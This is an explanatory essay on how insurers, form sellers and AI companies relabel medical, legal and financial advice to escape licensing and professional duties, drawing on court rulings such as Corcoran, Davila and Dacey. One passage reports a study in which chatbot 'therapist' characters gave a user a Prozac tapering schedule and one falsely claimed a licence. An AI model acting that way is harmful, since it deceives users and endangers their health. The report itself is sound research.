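# Calling it something else: how firms have avoided the duties of doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, and whether AI "information, not advice" does the same

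## Professional duties, and what a change of name can do to them

In the United States, a person needs a state licence to practise medicine or law, and an investment adviser generally has to register with a state or federal regulator. All of them owe the people they serve duties that an ordinary seller does not. Relabelling means describing an activity as something other than the regulated one, so that the licence requirement or the duty does not apply. Health insurers have described refusals of treatment as coverage decisions, legal publishers have described their products as forms, and brokers have described their recommendations as part of selling. AI companies now describe their chatbots' output as information, not advice.

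Whether a new name has any effect depends on what the duty attaches to. For example, a magazine can print "you can stop taking this drug," a doctor can say it to a patient, a chatbot can generate it in reply to a question, and an insurer's reviewer can say it in effect by refusing to pay for the next refill. If the statement is wrong, a person who acts on it may fall ill in all four cases, but the law treats the four sources very differently.

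### Licence, standard of care, fiduciary duty

New York's medical licensing law, the New York State Education Department's *Article 131*, requires an applicant to hold a medical degree, have satisfactory experience, pass an examination, be at least twenty-one and show good moral character. Licensed physicians answer to a state board that can discipline them for misconduct. People without a licence may not practise medicine or use the title "physician", with exceptions that include hospital residents, visiting doctors and emergencies. Firms would have far less reason to call the work something else if they could do it without a licence.

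*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) lists the protections that come with hiring a licensed lawyer: tested competence, confidentiality, attorney-client privilege, rules on how the lawyer holds client money, and a disciplinary system that can suspend the licence or order restitution. The client of an unlicensed helper has none of these, and usually cannot sue for legal malpractice because that claim requires an attorney-client relationship. The state can fine or jail the helper for unlicensed practice (doing reserved work without the licence), but this does not undo harm to the client, such as a missed deadline in a deportation case.

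A licence determines who may practise, and the standard of care is the skill and caution the law expects of a competent professional each time they act. Breaching that standard is malpractice. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of judge-made law called Restatements, approved its first Restatement of medical malpractice in 2024. The Restatement defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability*, 2025). Older cases relied more on what doctors customarily did.

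The standard applies only once a provider undertakes a patient's care. Hall, one of the Restatement's drafters, explains why in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*. Ordinary negligence law makes people answer only for risks they create, but a provider who undertakes a patient's care also takes on positive obligations. It can take little for a doctor to do this. Some courts have found a treatment relationship where the patient had only made an appointment, or where the doctor had discussed the case briefly, or only with a colleague. Lawyers commonly consult with a prospective client before agreeing on explicit terms, so they have more room to talk before a professional relationship begins. The Restatement now moves doctors some way towards the lawyers' position, except in emergencies.

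A competent professional can still steer a client towards whatever pays the professional best. Fiduciary duty addresses this by legally requiring the professional to put the client's interest first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US federal markets regulator, divides the duty into care and loyalty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The duty of care requires an adviser to ask about a retail client's finances, experience and goals and to give advice that suits them. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

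A doctor who tells a patient "you can stop taking this drug" is subject to all of these rules. The doctor needed a licence to say it. The patient can sue for resulting harm if a competent doctor would not have said it, for instance without first asking the dose. The doctor must also say it for the sake of the patient's health, not for a payment from the maker of a rival drug. Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, bases that last duty on the gap in knowledge between doctor and patient. The patient cannot check the advice and so has to trust the doctor.

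### Advice to one person, information to everyone

New York defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease" or other physical condition. In Washington State, the court rule in Washington Courts' *Definition of the Practice of Law* defines law practice as applying legal principles and judgment to "the circumstances or objectives of another" person or entity. The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, for compensation, "engages in the business of advising others" on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them.

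All three depend on applying knowledge to one person's case. Washington's rule explicitly mentions the other person's circumstances. New York's definition implies them through its verbs, because diagnosing, unlike describing a disease, is done to a particular person. The text of the Advisers Act is broader, since it also covers advice given "through publications or writings", which read literally would include a newsletter. The U.S. Supreme Court limited the Act's reach in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). It concluded from the Act's history that Congress was "primarily interested in regulating the business of rendering personalized investment advice", and it held that Lowe's newsletters fell within the Act's exclusion for genuine publications.

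Most relabelling relies on the distinction between personalised advice, which is a recommendation fitted to one person's facts, and general information, which is everything else. According to Escher and colleagues, anyone may supply general information about the law, but applying the law to an individual's situation can amount to unlicensed practice, whether a person, a book or a chatbot does it.

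The magazine clearly provides information rather than advice. Its article addresses no particular patient, so its publisher needs no medical licence and owes the reader no professional standard of care or loyalty. Courts have declined to hold publishers liable even after a reader's death. Patricia Smith bought a book called *The Last Chance Diet* in January 1977, followed its liquid protein diet under her physician's care, lost over 100 pounds and died of cardiac failure that summer. Her estate sued the author, the publisher and the physician, among others. By the time a Pennsylvania appeals court decided *Smith v. Linn* in 1989, dismissals and settlements had left the publisher as the only defendant. The court held that the First Amendment protected the book's publication and that a book was not a "product" for the purposes of strict liability. In *Sinai v. Books*, the federal appeals court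 for the Ninth Circuit likewise rejected a claim that publishers must investigate the accuracy of what they print. It cited its own 1991 ruling against readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms, allegedly because they relied on a book.

However, the Pennsylvania court was protecting a writer's theory and opinions, not everything in print. Judge Tamilia distinguished the instructions that a manufacturer packs with a medicine, and navigation charts, on which a limited class of users places absolute trust.

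Many services also fall between an article and a consultation. A columnist may publish an answer to one reader's letter, a questionnaire may sort readers into six types, and a program may ask for age, dose and symptoms before it displays a prewritten paragraph. Each takes in a little more of one person's case than the last, and the definitions do not mark where information becomes advice.

### Four ways a new name can work

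Some names imply that the activity falls **outside the definition** altogether. The most common is "general information", which Washington's rule expressly allows people to provide. If the description is accurate, the activity never needed a license. If it is inaccurate, the name should make no difference, because the definition depends on whether the provider applies law to particular circumstances, not on what it calls the service.

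A firm can also rely on an **exemption**, which permits an activity even if it falls within the definition. Washington permits certain activities, including the sale of legal forms in any format, "whether or not they constitute the practice of law". Texas went further after a federal court found in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for producing wills and similar documents, amounted to the practice of law. The legislature responded by excluding software from the definition if it carries a disclaimer. An exemption from licensing does not necessarily remove a provider's other duties, and Washington's rule leaves the standards for civil liability unchanged.

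A new name can also move an activity to **another regulator or another body of law**. Brokers, for example, answer to a separate SEC standard when they recommend a security to a retail customer. The insurer's reviewer in the running example depends on a similar move. In utilization review, an insurer checks whether treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer may be a licensed doctor who applies medical knowledge to one patient's file, which looks much like the functions in New York's definition. Insurers have nonetheless argued in court that the result is a decision about coverage, not care, so contract and benefit-plan law governs it instead of malpractice law.

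Other rules are also more lenient towards reviewers than towards treating doctors. New York shields members of utilization review committees at hospitals and health maintenance organisations from damages if they acted without malice and reasonably believed, after reasonable investigation, that their decision was warranted. Hall cites examinations for insurers and employers as a standard case of a doctor taking on only limited responsibility. So a patient who takes a refusal letter to imply "you can stop taking this drug" may be dealing with a doctor who owes them much less than a doctor normally would.

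Finally, a disclaimer can weaken the claim that the client relied on the service. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *General definition*, giving paid counsel about legal rights is law practice "where a relationship of trust or reliance exists". A notice telling users not to rely on the service directly addresses that condition. It helps less when the service drafts legal documents for another person, because Nebraska attaches no such condition to drafting.

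Investment law restricts disclaimers much more. The SEC considers an adviser's statement that it "will not act as a fiduciary" inconsistent with the Advisers Act, however sophisticated the client is. It also sees few if any circumstances in which an adviser may use a clause with retail clients that purports to excuse liability the client cannot legally waive, because such a clause is likely to mislead clients into not using rights they still have. After full disclosure, adviser and client may agree on a smaller job, such as a single financial plan for a one-time fee, and the duty then covers that job. This distinction is sensible because a firm can honestly limit what it does for a client, but it should not be able to do the whole job and deny the advisory relationship.

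### The label test and the functional test

These arguments depend on whether a court uses a label test, which looks at what the provider calls the service or disclaims, or a functional test, which looks at what the service does for the person who uses it. The West Virginia State Bar's *Definition of the Practice of Law* (2020) is strongly functional. It covers advice that applies legal principles to another person's facts "with or without compensation and whether or not in connection with another activity", so a provider cannot avoid it by saying the advice was only a free extra to some other business. An older Texas ethics provision for lawyers, *EC 3-5*, used the word "functionally" and described the essence of legal work as relating the general body of law to a client's specific problem.

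Actual rules combine tests of what a service is called with tests of what it does. The Texas software exemption, for example, is a label test within a functional definition. Labels can create liability as well as remove it. Nebraska treats presenting oneself to the public as a licensed professional ("holding out") as practicing law in itself, and New York reserves both the title of physician and the work for license holders.

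The two tests give the most sharply different results for chatbots. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) examined five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, a role-play platform whose users create the characters. One researcher, posing as an adult who was unhappy on antidepressants, held a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. The characters at first urged caution, but two of the five later supported the user's wish to come off Prozac and supplied a schedule for doing so. One of those two suggested an initial cut of 20 percent. One character also falsely claimed to hold a licence. The study shows that this can happen, but five conversations are too few to show how often.

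Under a label test, the company owes little, because its own terms forbid characters that give medical advice. Under a functional test, a dosing schedule for a particular drug, given to a user who has described their symptoms and history, is much closer to what a doctor tells a patient than to what a magazine prints. The false claim to hold a licence weakens the company's position under either test. PhillyVoice reported that Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over characters that allegedly posed as licensed professionals. Yet according to *Through the AI-Looking Glass and What Consumers Find There* (2025), a law journal article, a company that posts suitable disclaimers can in practice put a legal chatbot online and call it whatever it likes.

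Even under the functional test, it is unclear who would carry the duty. Software has no medical degree or moral character for a board to assess. Haupt notes that the threat of discipline may correct a human professional's conduct but is unlikely to correct a machine-learning system's, and suggests licensing the system in advance where it advises without supervision. An insurer has accused OpenAI of unlicensed law practice through ChatGPT, and OpenAI has argued that its product "is not a 'person,' but a tool".

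### Two views of licensing

How much this matters depends partly on what one thinks licences are for. The traditional view is that they protect the public. A comment in the Texas conduct rules for lawyers, under the heading *Law Firms and Associations*, justifies the restriction as protection against unqualified people in a field where clients generally cannot judge the service for themselves.

The rival view is that licences protect incumbents from competition. Markovich (2026), who heads a legal technology association, argues in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* that software should be left to the law of fraud, negligence and false advertising, because many users would otherwise have no help at all. Markovich quotes Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who in 2024 doubted that aggressive enforcement of the "lawyers' monopoly on legal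 service" would serve the public.

Escher and colleagues want authorities to act against chatbots, but they acknowledge some evidence for the rival view. Earlier research found that lawyers file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious consumer injuries in a year. The second finding is hard to interpret, because a person without a lawyer may never learn that the advice was bad. Haupt adds that even critics of licensing tend to accept it where incompetence can do great harm, which is a better argument for policing the sentence about the drug than for policing a form lease.

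## Court rulings on insurers that said they decided coverage, not care

American health insurers used to decide whether a policy covered a treatment after the patient had received it, so a refusal left someone else with the cost. To slow the rise in health costs, insurers and employers moved much of this checking to before or during treatment in the 1980s. A refusal at that stage can mean the patient goes without the treatment, and some patients who were harmed sued the insurers as they would have sued a doctor. The insurers replied that their reviewers had decided only what the policy would pay for.

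### How utilization review works

In *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc.* (1992), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, described the usual review of a hospital stay. The patient's doctor recommends admission and asks the insurer, or a review company hired by the employer, for advance approval, called precertification. Reviewers who have not examined the patient compare the medical records with clinical guidelines, and may discuss the case with the treating doctor or ask for a second opinion. They then approve the stay, refuse it or approve something cheaper. After admission, they keep checking whether the patient still needs to be in hospital.

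A patient whose insurer refuses coverage can still go ahead with the treatment, pay the bill and try to recover the money, or can appeal. Under Arizona Revised Statutes' *External independent review; expedited external independent review* (2005), for example, a member who had lost both an informal reconsideration and a formal appeal had thirty days to ask for an independent review outside the insurer. These options help little if the patient needs the treatment this week and cannot pay for it.

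Health plans commonly promise to pay only for "medically necessary" care, so many refusals depend on that phrase. A 1999 report by the American Medical Association's ethics council, reprinted in *10.1.1 Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022), found that insurers, doctors, legislators and patients did not agree on its meaning. Insurers often define it in legalistic terms in their contracts, while patients may take it in its ordinary sense. The council argued that under any definition, somebody has to weigh the clinical reasons for the treatment in each patient's case.

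Some coverage questions require no medical judgment. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court separated "eligibility decisions", such as whether a plan pays for acupuncture, from "treatment decisions" about how to diagnose and treat a patient. A clerk with a copy of the policy can make many eligibility decisions. But the Court observed that coverage questions are more often about when and how to treat a patient. A plan may cover surgery in general, but someone must still judge whether a particular patient needs it now. The Court called these mixed decisions, and nearly all the litigation described here concerns them.

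Medical directors are doctors whom insurers employ to make or oversee coverage decisions. In a report excerpted in California Healthline's *HMO Liability*, Charles Kahn, an officer of the insurers' trade association, gave the industry's position: "Medical directors are not telling the patient what to do." He said they judge what the policy should pay for. Thomas Stevens of Mississippi's medical licensing board replied that medical directors take away the money and know that this influences the patient's decision.

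Kahn's argument has some merit. A plan has limited funds and many members, and the American Medical Association accepts that a medical director cannot be one patient's advocate in the way that the treating doctor is. A reviewer who had to approve whatever the treating doctor recommended could not do the job. These are good reasons to give the reviewer a different duty, but much weaker reasons to say that the reviewer's decision involves no medicine.

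### *Corcoran*: medical advice without a malpractice claim

Florence Corcoran, a South Central Bell employee, became pregnant in early 1989. Her obstetrician, Jason Collins, considered the pregnancy high-risk. Near the end of her 1988 pregnancy, he had ordered her into hospital, and when the fetus went into distress he performed a successful Caesarean section in the 36th week. As her 1989 delivery date approached, he again ordered her into hospital so that he could monitor the fetus around the clock.

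Bell's benefit plan required advance approval for overnight hospital stays, and Bell had hired United HealthCare to decide whether to approve them. United found hospitalization unnecessary and instead authorized ten hours a day of home nursing. Corcoran entered the hospital on October 3 but went home on October 12 because United had not approved the stay. On October 25, while no nurse was on duty, the fetus went into distress and died. The court never learned who at United had made the decision.

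When Corcoran applied to Bell for disability benefits earlier in the pregnancy, Bell's medical consultant asked a second obstetrician for an opinion without telling her or Collins. That obstetrician warned that the company would be "at considerable risk" in going against her doctor's recommendation. Bell denied the benefits, and nothing in the judgment indicates that United ever saw the warning.

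Corcoran and her husband sued for wrongful death under Louisiana law, arguing that their claim was essentially for malpractice by United. United answered that it had only applied the plan's eligibility criteria, as any claims office would. It relied on a notice in the plan summary that all decisions about medical care were up to the employee and the employee's doctor.

The Fifth Circuit did not accept that description. The judges looked at what United did and what it had told Bell's employees it would do. United had promised in its booklet that medical professionals would independently review the patient's condition, assess the need for hospitalization and discuss alternative treatments with the patient's doctor. The judges concluded that "United gives medical advice". They allowed that the notice might show United was not Corcoran's doctor, but did not think it changed the nature of the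 decision.

They also explained that a patient whose insurer reviews the bill afterwards runs some risk of having to pay but has already had the treatment, while a patient who hears beforehand that the plan will not pay is far less likely to go ahead. Insurers expect advance review to save money because patients tend to follow the decision. Bell's plan also penalized employees who ignored United's decision. They lost 20 percent of their benefits for the rest of the year or until they reached an annual limit on out-of-pocket costs, which rose from $1,000 to $1,250. An employee could get the penalty waived by proving on appeal that the treatment was appropriate.

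The family won on the functional test but lost the case because of ERISA. Congress passed ERISA in 1974 to protect members of employee benefit plans and to give the plans one national set of rules. It displaces state laws insofar as they "relate to" such a plan, and in 1987 the Supreme Court had applied it to bar lawsuits under state law over the mishandling of benefit claims. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that United had made its medical decision to determine what Bell's plan would pay for, so the family was suing over the handling of a benefit claim, even though that handling consisted of medical judgment. The judges added that if each state set its own standard for reviewers, review would cost more and plans would have less money left for members.

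In a malpractice case the parents could have sought compensation for the loss of their child's love and companionship, for the worsening of Mrs. Corcoran's depression, and for its effect on the marriage. They might not have succeeded, because no Louisiana court had yet decided whether a review company could be liable for negligence, and the Fifth Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that it could. ERISA lets a plan member sue for benefits due under the plan, which here meant the hospital stay. The trial judge noted that Corcoran could have sued for the stay before entering hospital, or stayed there, paid the bill and sued to recover it. She had done neither, and the plan had already paid every covered expense she had incurred, so by the time she sued, a claim for the denied benefit would have brought her no money.

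The Corcorans also sought emotional distress damages under ERISA's provision for "equitable relief", but the court refused those too. The judges acknowledged that the family had "no remedy, state or federal, for what may have been a serious mistake". They worried that bad medical judgments would cost benefit plans nothing, and they suggested that Congress reconsider ERISA, which it had passed before advance review existed on this scale.

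Patients outside ERISA had a better chance in court. In *Wilson v. Blue Cross of Southern California* (1990), a California court let a suit proceed against a company that had found further hospital care unnecessary for a patient who then died by suicide. The plaintiff later settled with the company. But in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), another California court had held the doctor who discharged the patient responsible, not the state programme that had refused to pay for a longer stay. When ERISA does not apply, the patient still has to prove that the refusal caused the injury, even though a doctor or the patient made the final choice.

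### Medical boards and the insurer's doctor

A state medical board cannot award a patient compensation, but it can discipline a doctor it has licensed. In the 1990s several boards turned their attention to doctors who worked for insurers. These cases tested the argument that insurers decided coverage, not care, separately from whether a patient was owed compensation.

In December 1992 Sherrian Beagle, who had had nausea and pain for six months, was about to have her gallbladder removed when Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Arizona refused approval. According to Phoenix New Times' *When Is a Doctor Not a Doctor?*, the insurer's medical director, John Murphy, noted that an ultrasound had found no stones and that she had no fever. He thought she had irritable colon syndrome, which doctors do not normally treat with surgery. He offered to pay for a third doctor to examine her and to abide by the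 result. Beagle declined, had the operation, and felt fine afterwards. Blue Cross paid after laboratory tests confirmed that she had needed it.

Beagle complained to the state insurance department, which found no wrongdoing. Her surgeon complained to the medical board. Murphy told the board that, as an insurer's medical director, he was "not involved in the practice of medicine". That is hard to reconcile with his reading a patient's test results and proposing a different diagnosis. The board examined twenty of his refusals and voted to send him a letter of concern, the mildest action it could take. Blue Cross and Murphy went to court to stop the letter.

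The Arizona Court of Appeals ruled in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997) that the board had the power to investigate Murphy. FindLaw's *HMO Medical Directors and Professional Sanctions*, a 1998 article by a health lawyer, quotes the court's reasoning at length. Blue Cross's contract defined necessary care partly by the standards of good medical practice in Arizona, so Murphy could not apply it without making a medical judgment. He had replaced two doctors' judgment with his own, and the court could find "no other way to characterize" the decision than as a medical one. Arizona's highest court declined to review the ruling. The consequence for Murphy was one letter in his licence file.

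The Missouri Supreme Court went further in *State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts v. Fallon* (2001). Richard Fallon, a medical director for Prudential Health Care, had found an operation "not medically necessary". After an oral surgeon complained, the state medical board ordered Fallon to attend an interview, and he did not go. He argued that ERISA displaced the board's authority and that only the insurance department could supervise utilization review.

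The court divided the refusal into two decisions. Prudential made an administrative decision when it chose to cover such surgery only if a medical director found it necessary. Fallon then made what the judges called "a purely medical decision" about a specific patient. The insurance department could supervise the administrative decision, and the medical board could supervise the doctor. ERISA did not block the board's inquiry, because the inquiry would neither change what the plan covered nor help the patient enforce a claim. The judges noted that the patient could not sue Fallon for malpractice either. The ruling only enforced the board's order for Fallon to appear, so the court did not consider whether he had been careless.

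Insurers could cite one decision in their favour, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Morris v. District of Columbia Board of Medicine* (1997). The board had refused a licence to Gregory Morris, a senior doctor at the local Blue Cross company, saying he had already been practising in the District without one. It had earlier offered him a licence if he paid a $3,600 fine, $100 for each month of alleged unlicensed practice. The board argued that he "treated" patients because his work influenced the care they received.

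The court rejected this theory as far too broad, since it would turn much of the insurance business into medical practice. But Morris's job also differed greatly from Murphy's. He built the insurer's network of doctors and ran reviews of claims after treatment, in which outside physicians made the recommendations. He had no vote, and no witness contradicted his account that he merely passed the recommendations on. Morris conceded that if he had contributed to the recommendations as a doctor, he would have been practising medicine. The judges added that an administrator who regularly questioned doctors' treatment decisions might well be practising medicine, and that an administrator's actions mattered more than his title.

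*Morris* is therefore weak support for the insurers' general claim. The American Medical Association treated it as broadly consistent with *Murphy*, and both rulings treat judgments like the one in *Murphy*, made after reading a patient's file, as medical. The D.C. judges added a sensible limit, that affecting a patient's care is not enough to make a decision the practice of medicine. Otherwise, an executive with no medical training could be prosecuted for unlicensed practice.

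Legislators can settle by statute whether deciding coverage counts as practising medicine. The Federation of State Medical Boards has recommended that every state count decisions about the medical necessity of proposed treatment as practising medicine. New York's public health law, by contrast, says that a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a plan that receives a fixed fee per member and arranges the member's care, is not practising medicine when it provides health services through its plan. FindLaw points out that a doctor who refuses treatment for a New York HMO could therefore be practising medicine even though the HMO is not.

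The same article gives reasons to doubt that discipline will accomplish much. Proceedings are slow, and a board usually looks for repeated lapses serious enough to cast doubt on a doctor's basic competence. Frequent complaints might also drive capable doctors out of these jobs, leaving patients with worse reviewers. Still, a doctor who knows that a board can examine twenty of his refusals has some reason to read the next file carefully, and preemption had removed most of his other reasons to do so.

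### Damages: *Pegram*, the Texas statute and *Davila*

In *Pegram*, the doctor who refused the care was also treating the patient. Cynthia Herdrich belonged to Carle, an HMO owned by its physicians. Lori Pegram, a Carle doctor, found an inflamed mass measuring six by eight centimetres in Herdrich's abdomen and had her wait eight more days for an ultrasound at a Carle facility more than fifty miles away. Herdrich's appendix ruptured before the ultrasound. A jury found malpractice and awarded her $35,000.

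Herdrich also argued that Carle had breached a fiduciary duty under ERISA, because its doctors shared the year-end profit and so gained by withholding care. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim, holding that Congress had not meant to treat an HMO as a fiduciary when its own doctors make decisions that mix treatment and coverage. The justices reasoned that every HMO gives its doctors some reason to limit treatment, and that a rule against such incentives would abolish for-profit HMOs, which Congress had promoted for 27 years. They also saw no point in a federal claim that would in practice repeat the malpractice claim.

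Patients' lawyers thought that if a mixed decision by an HMO's doctor was not an act of plan administration, a mixed decision by an insurer's reviewer might not be one either. Texas had already passed a statute that made insurers and HMOs liable for harm caused by failing "to exercise ordinary care when making health care treatment decisions". In 2002 the Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the Corcorans ten years earlier, allowed patients to sue under it.

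The U.S. Supreme Court heard two of those patients' cases in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004). Juan Davila's doctor prescribed Vioxx for arthritis pain, and Aetna refused to pay for it. Davila took another drug, Naprosyn, and alleged that it caused a severe reaction that put him in hospital. Ruby Calad had major surgery, and a CIGNA discharge nurse refused to approve more than one day in hospital, against the advice of Calad's doctor. Calad went home, suffered complications and had to return. Both patients argued that the Texas duty of care did not depend on the terms of their plans.

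The Court disagreed unanimously. It reasoned that Congress had meant the remedies listed in ERISA to be the only ones. If a patient could at some point have sued for the benefit under ERISA, and the insurer had breached no duty independent of ERISA and the plan, the state claim could not proceed. Davila and Calad could have sued for the drug and the hospital days. The Texas duty was not independent, because under the Texas statute insurers did not have to provide treatment their plans did not cover. A court would therefore have to read Davila's plan to decide whether Aetna was liable.

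The justices also applied the functional test here, and it worked against the patients. The Fifth Circuit had thought it important that the patients were suing for negligence rather than breach of contract. The Supreme Court replied that if a claim's name decided the matter, people could escape ERISA by "relabeling" their contract claims as torts. That is a fair point about pleading, but it leaves patients with no way to pursue a complaint about the reviewer's medical judgment.

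The Court also distinguished *Pegram*. Aetna and CIGNA neither treated these patients nor employed the doctors who did, so the justices classed their refusals as "pure eligibility decisions", even if medical judgment went into them. Three years earlier, Missouri's judges had called the same kind of finding "purely medical". The rulings are compatible because one concerned a lawsuit and the other a licence. Together they mean that a doctor who wrongly finds an operation unnecessary in their own clinic can be sued for malpractice, while a doctor who makes the same mistake as an outside reviewer for an employer's plan can face a medical board but generally can't be sued by the patient.

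Greenhouse (2004) reported in *Justices Limit Ability to Sue Health Plans* that the decision overrode the laws of Texas and nine other states, and that ERISA applied to health plans covering about 140 million people. ERISA does not cover people who buy their own policies, or most employees of governments and churches.

Davila and Calad could have asked for an injunction, or paid for the care themselves and claimed the money back. The second option depends on having the money, and both depend on recognising the refusal as a mistake before it does harm. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, agreed that precedent required the result but described a "regulatory vacuum", in which federal law displaces nearly every state remedy and supplies very few replacements. She noted that, since the Court regarded insurers deciding claims as fiduciaries, a patient might be able to seek compensation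 for a fiduciary's breach of trust. In *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011) the Court indicated that such relief could be available, and lower courts have since disagreed about how far it goes.

### What the rulings leave out

These cases don't show how often reviewers get it wrong, because in *Corcoran* and *Davila* the judges ruled before any trial on whether the reviewer had been careless or whether the refusal had caused the injury. The treating doctor's recommendation can also be the dangerous one. Aetna had refused to approve Vioxx for Davila, and three months after the *Davila* ruling Merck withdrew the drug from the market because of its risk to the heart, though that does not prove that Aetna's refusal was right.

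Reported cases are also a badly skewed sample. They rarely include patients who accepted a refusal and stayed ill, or patients who were spared a needless operation. United told Bell's employees in a booklet that studies had found up to a third of surgery might be unnecessary. Courts heard from people for whom advance review went terribly, and from only a few of those, because after *Davila* a lawyer had little reason to take a case worth the price of one prescription. Appellate rulings are good evidence of what the law allows, but counts of denials and appeals are better evidence of how reviewers perform.

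### Algorithms in claims review

The reviewers in these cases were doctors and nurses, but insurers now also use software. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a 2023 lawsuit in Minnesota, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families alleged that the company used these estimates to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps inform caregivers about what a patient may need. In *Corcoran*, by contrast, United had argued that its reviewers decided coverage and left care to the doctor.

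The patients in the Minnesota case belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the federal programme for older people, so the preemption argument rested on Medicare law instead of ERISA. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims as preempted but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court could check whether the company had kept that promise without questioning Medicare's rules.

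Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnosis and flags mismatches for refusal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has replied that the system only matches codes, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because it operates after treatment. The second point is fair under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about timing, although the patient may still receive the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed, because the plans assigned decisions on medical necessity to a medical director.

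In both lawsuits the patients made progress by holding the insurer to its own description of the service. That approach works only until the insurer rewrites the description, whereas a legislature or regulator can set the requirement directly. The Arizona Department of Insurance's *Utilization Review Laws Applicable to Health Care Insurers and Third Party Administrators* (2007) told insurers that even "coverage-only" decisions, which involve no clinical review, counted as regulated utilization review, and that only a certified or accredited review agent could make them. An insurer in Arizona therefore could not avoid these rules by calling a refusal a coverage decision.

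California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars algorithms from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. In effect, California has adopted the Missouri court's view that necessity is a medical decision. The law binds insurers and HMOs that the state regulates, but generally not plans that employers fund themselves, such as Florence Corcoran's, because ERISA stops states from regulating those as insurance.

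## Court rulings on legal forms, software and websites

In the insurance cases, a doctor or nurse had usually judged a patient's file, and the two sides argued over what to call that judgment. People who sell help with legal paperwork go further, claiming that they supply only a book, typing or a program and that the customer makes every decision. Since the 1960s, courts have assessed that claim for products that do more and more of the work once left to the customer.

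The restriction on unlicensed legal practice originally concerned who could speak for someone else in court. Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that many American states once let almost anyone do so. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, to protect litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In the late 1800s lawyers' work spread to contracts and other papers outside court, and companies began doing that work without lawyers. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917. Such rules protected clients from incompetence but also shielded lawyers from competition, and judges in the later cases often felt they had to say which purpose they had in mind.

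### A book of forms and a typing service

Norman Dacey, a Connecticut estate planner who was not a lawyer, wrote *How to Avoid Probate!* in 1965. The book recommended trusts as a way around probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. It had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of tear-out forms with instructions, and it sold some 600,000 copies. A Connecticut court had already stopped Dacey from preparing wills and trusts for customers he met in person, to whom he also sold fund shares on commission. The New York County Lawyers' Association went to court to stop the book, and a judge fined Dacey $250 for contempt.

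An appeals court upheld the fine in 1967. The majority in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey* held that selecting the proper form and explaining how to fill it in "is lawyers' work". They thought it senseless to let someone sell advice "on a wholesale basis" that he could not lawfully give to one person. Justice Harold Stevens, dissenting, replied that Dacey had no contact with his readers and offered only "general advice on common problems". He said readers chose their own forms without relying on Dacey, and added that nobody had produced evidence of harm to a reader. According to Time's *Probate*, New York's highest court sided with Stevens by 6 to 1.

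The majority's rule would have covered many ordinary law books, which also combine explanations with forms, though the majority had reason to suspect relabelling because Dacey had turned a forbidden consultation into a book. Stevens's rule depended on whether anyone had applied the law to a particular reader's case, and nobody had done so through Dacey's book.

In Florida, Marilyn Brumbaugh advertised as "Marilyn's Secretarial Service" and charged $50 to type the papers for a "Do-It-Yourself" divorce. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Supreme Court of Florida found that she did more than type. She kept four sets of divorce papers, asked customers about custody, child support and alimony, chose the set that fitted, and explained where to file it. She had helped several hundred people in two years. None of them thought she was a lawyer, and the case came from members of the Florida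 Bar, not from a customer.

The Florida court had previously forbidden sellers to include instructions with legal forms, but it now allowed general printed instructions. It also allowed Brumbaugh to type forms as long as she only copied what customers gave her in writing. She could not ask or answer questions about which forms a customer needed, how to fill them in, where to file them or what evidence to present. The judges reasoned that her clients had relied on her to prepare the papers properly, whatever she called herself.

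Under this rule Brumbaugh could not correct a customer's mistakes, which seems perverse. According to The Florida Bar, the state's lawyers' organisation, Florida changed its rules in 1987 after criticism, to permit limited conversation about forms that its supreme court has approved. For other forms, the rules published by The Florida Bar (2026) still protect only a typist who copies written information.

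### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Texas notice

Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that Parsons Technology sold in shops on CD, asked customers the kind of questions that Brumbaugh was not allowed to ask. It contained more than 100 legal forms, including seven kinds of will. According to Casebriefs' *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, Parsons advertised on the box that the program would "interview you in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation". When a customer first started it, a notice appeared warning that the program could not provide information for the customer's exact situation. After that, customers saw the notice only if they looked for it in the help menu.

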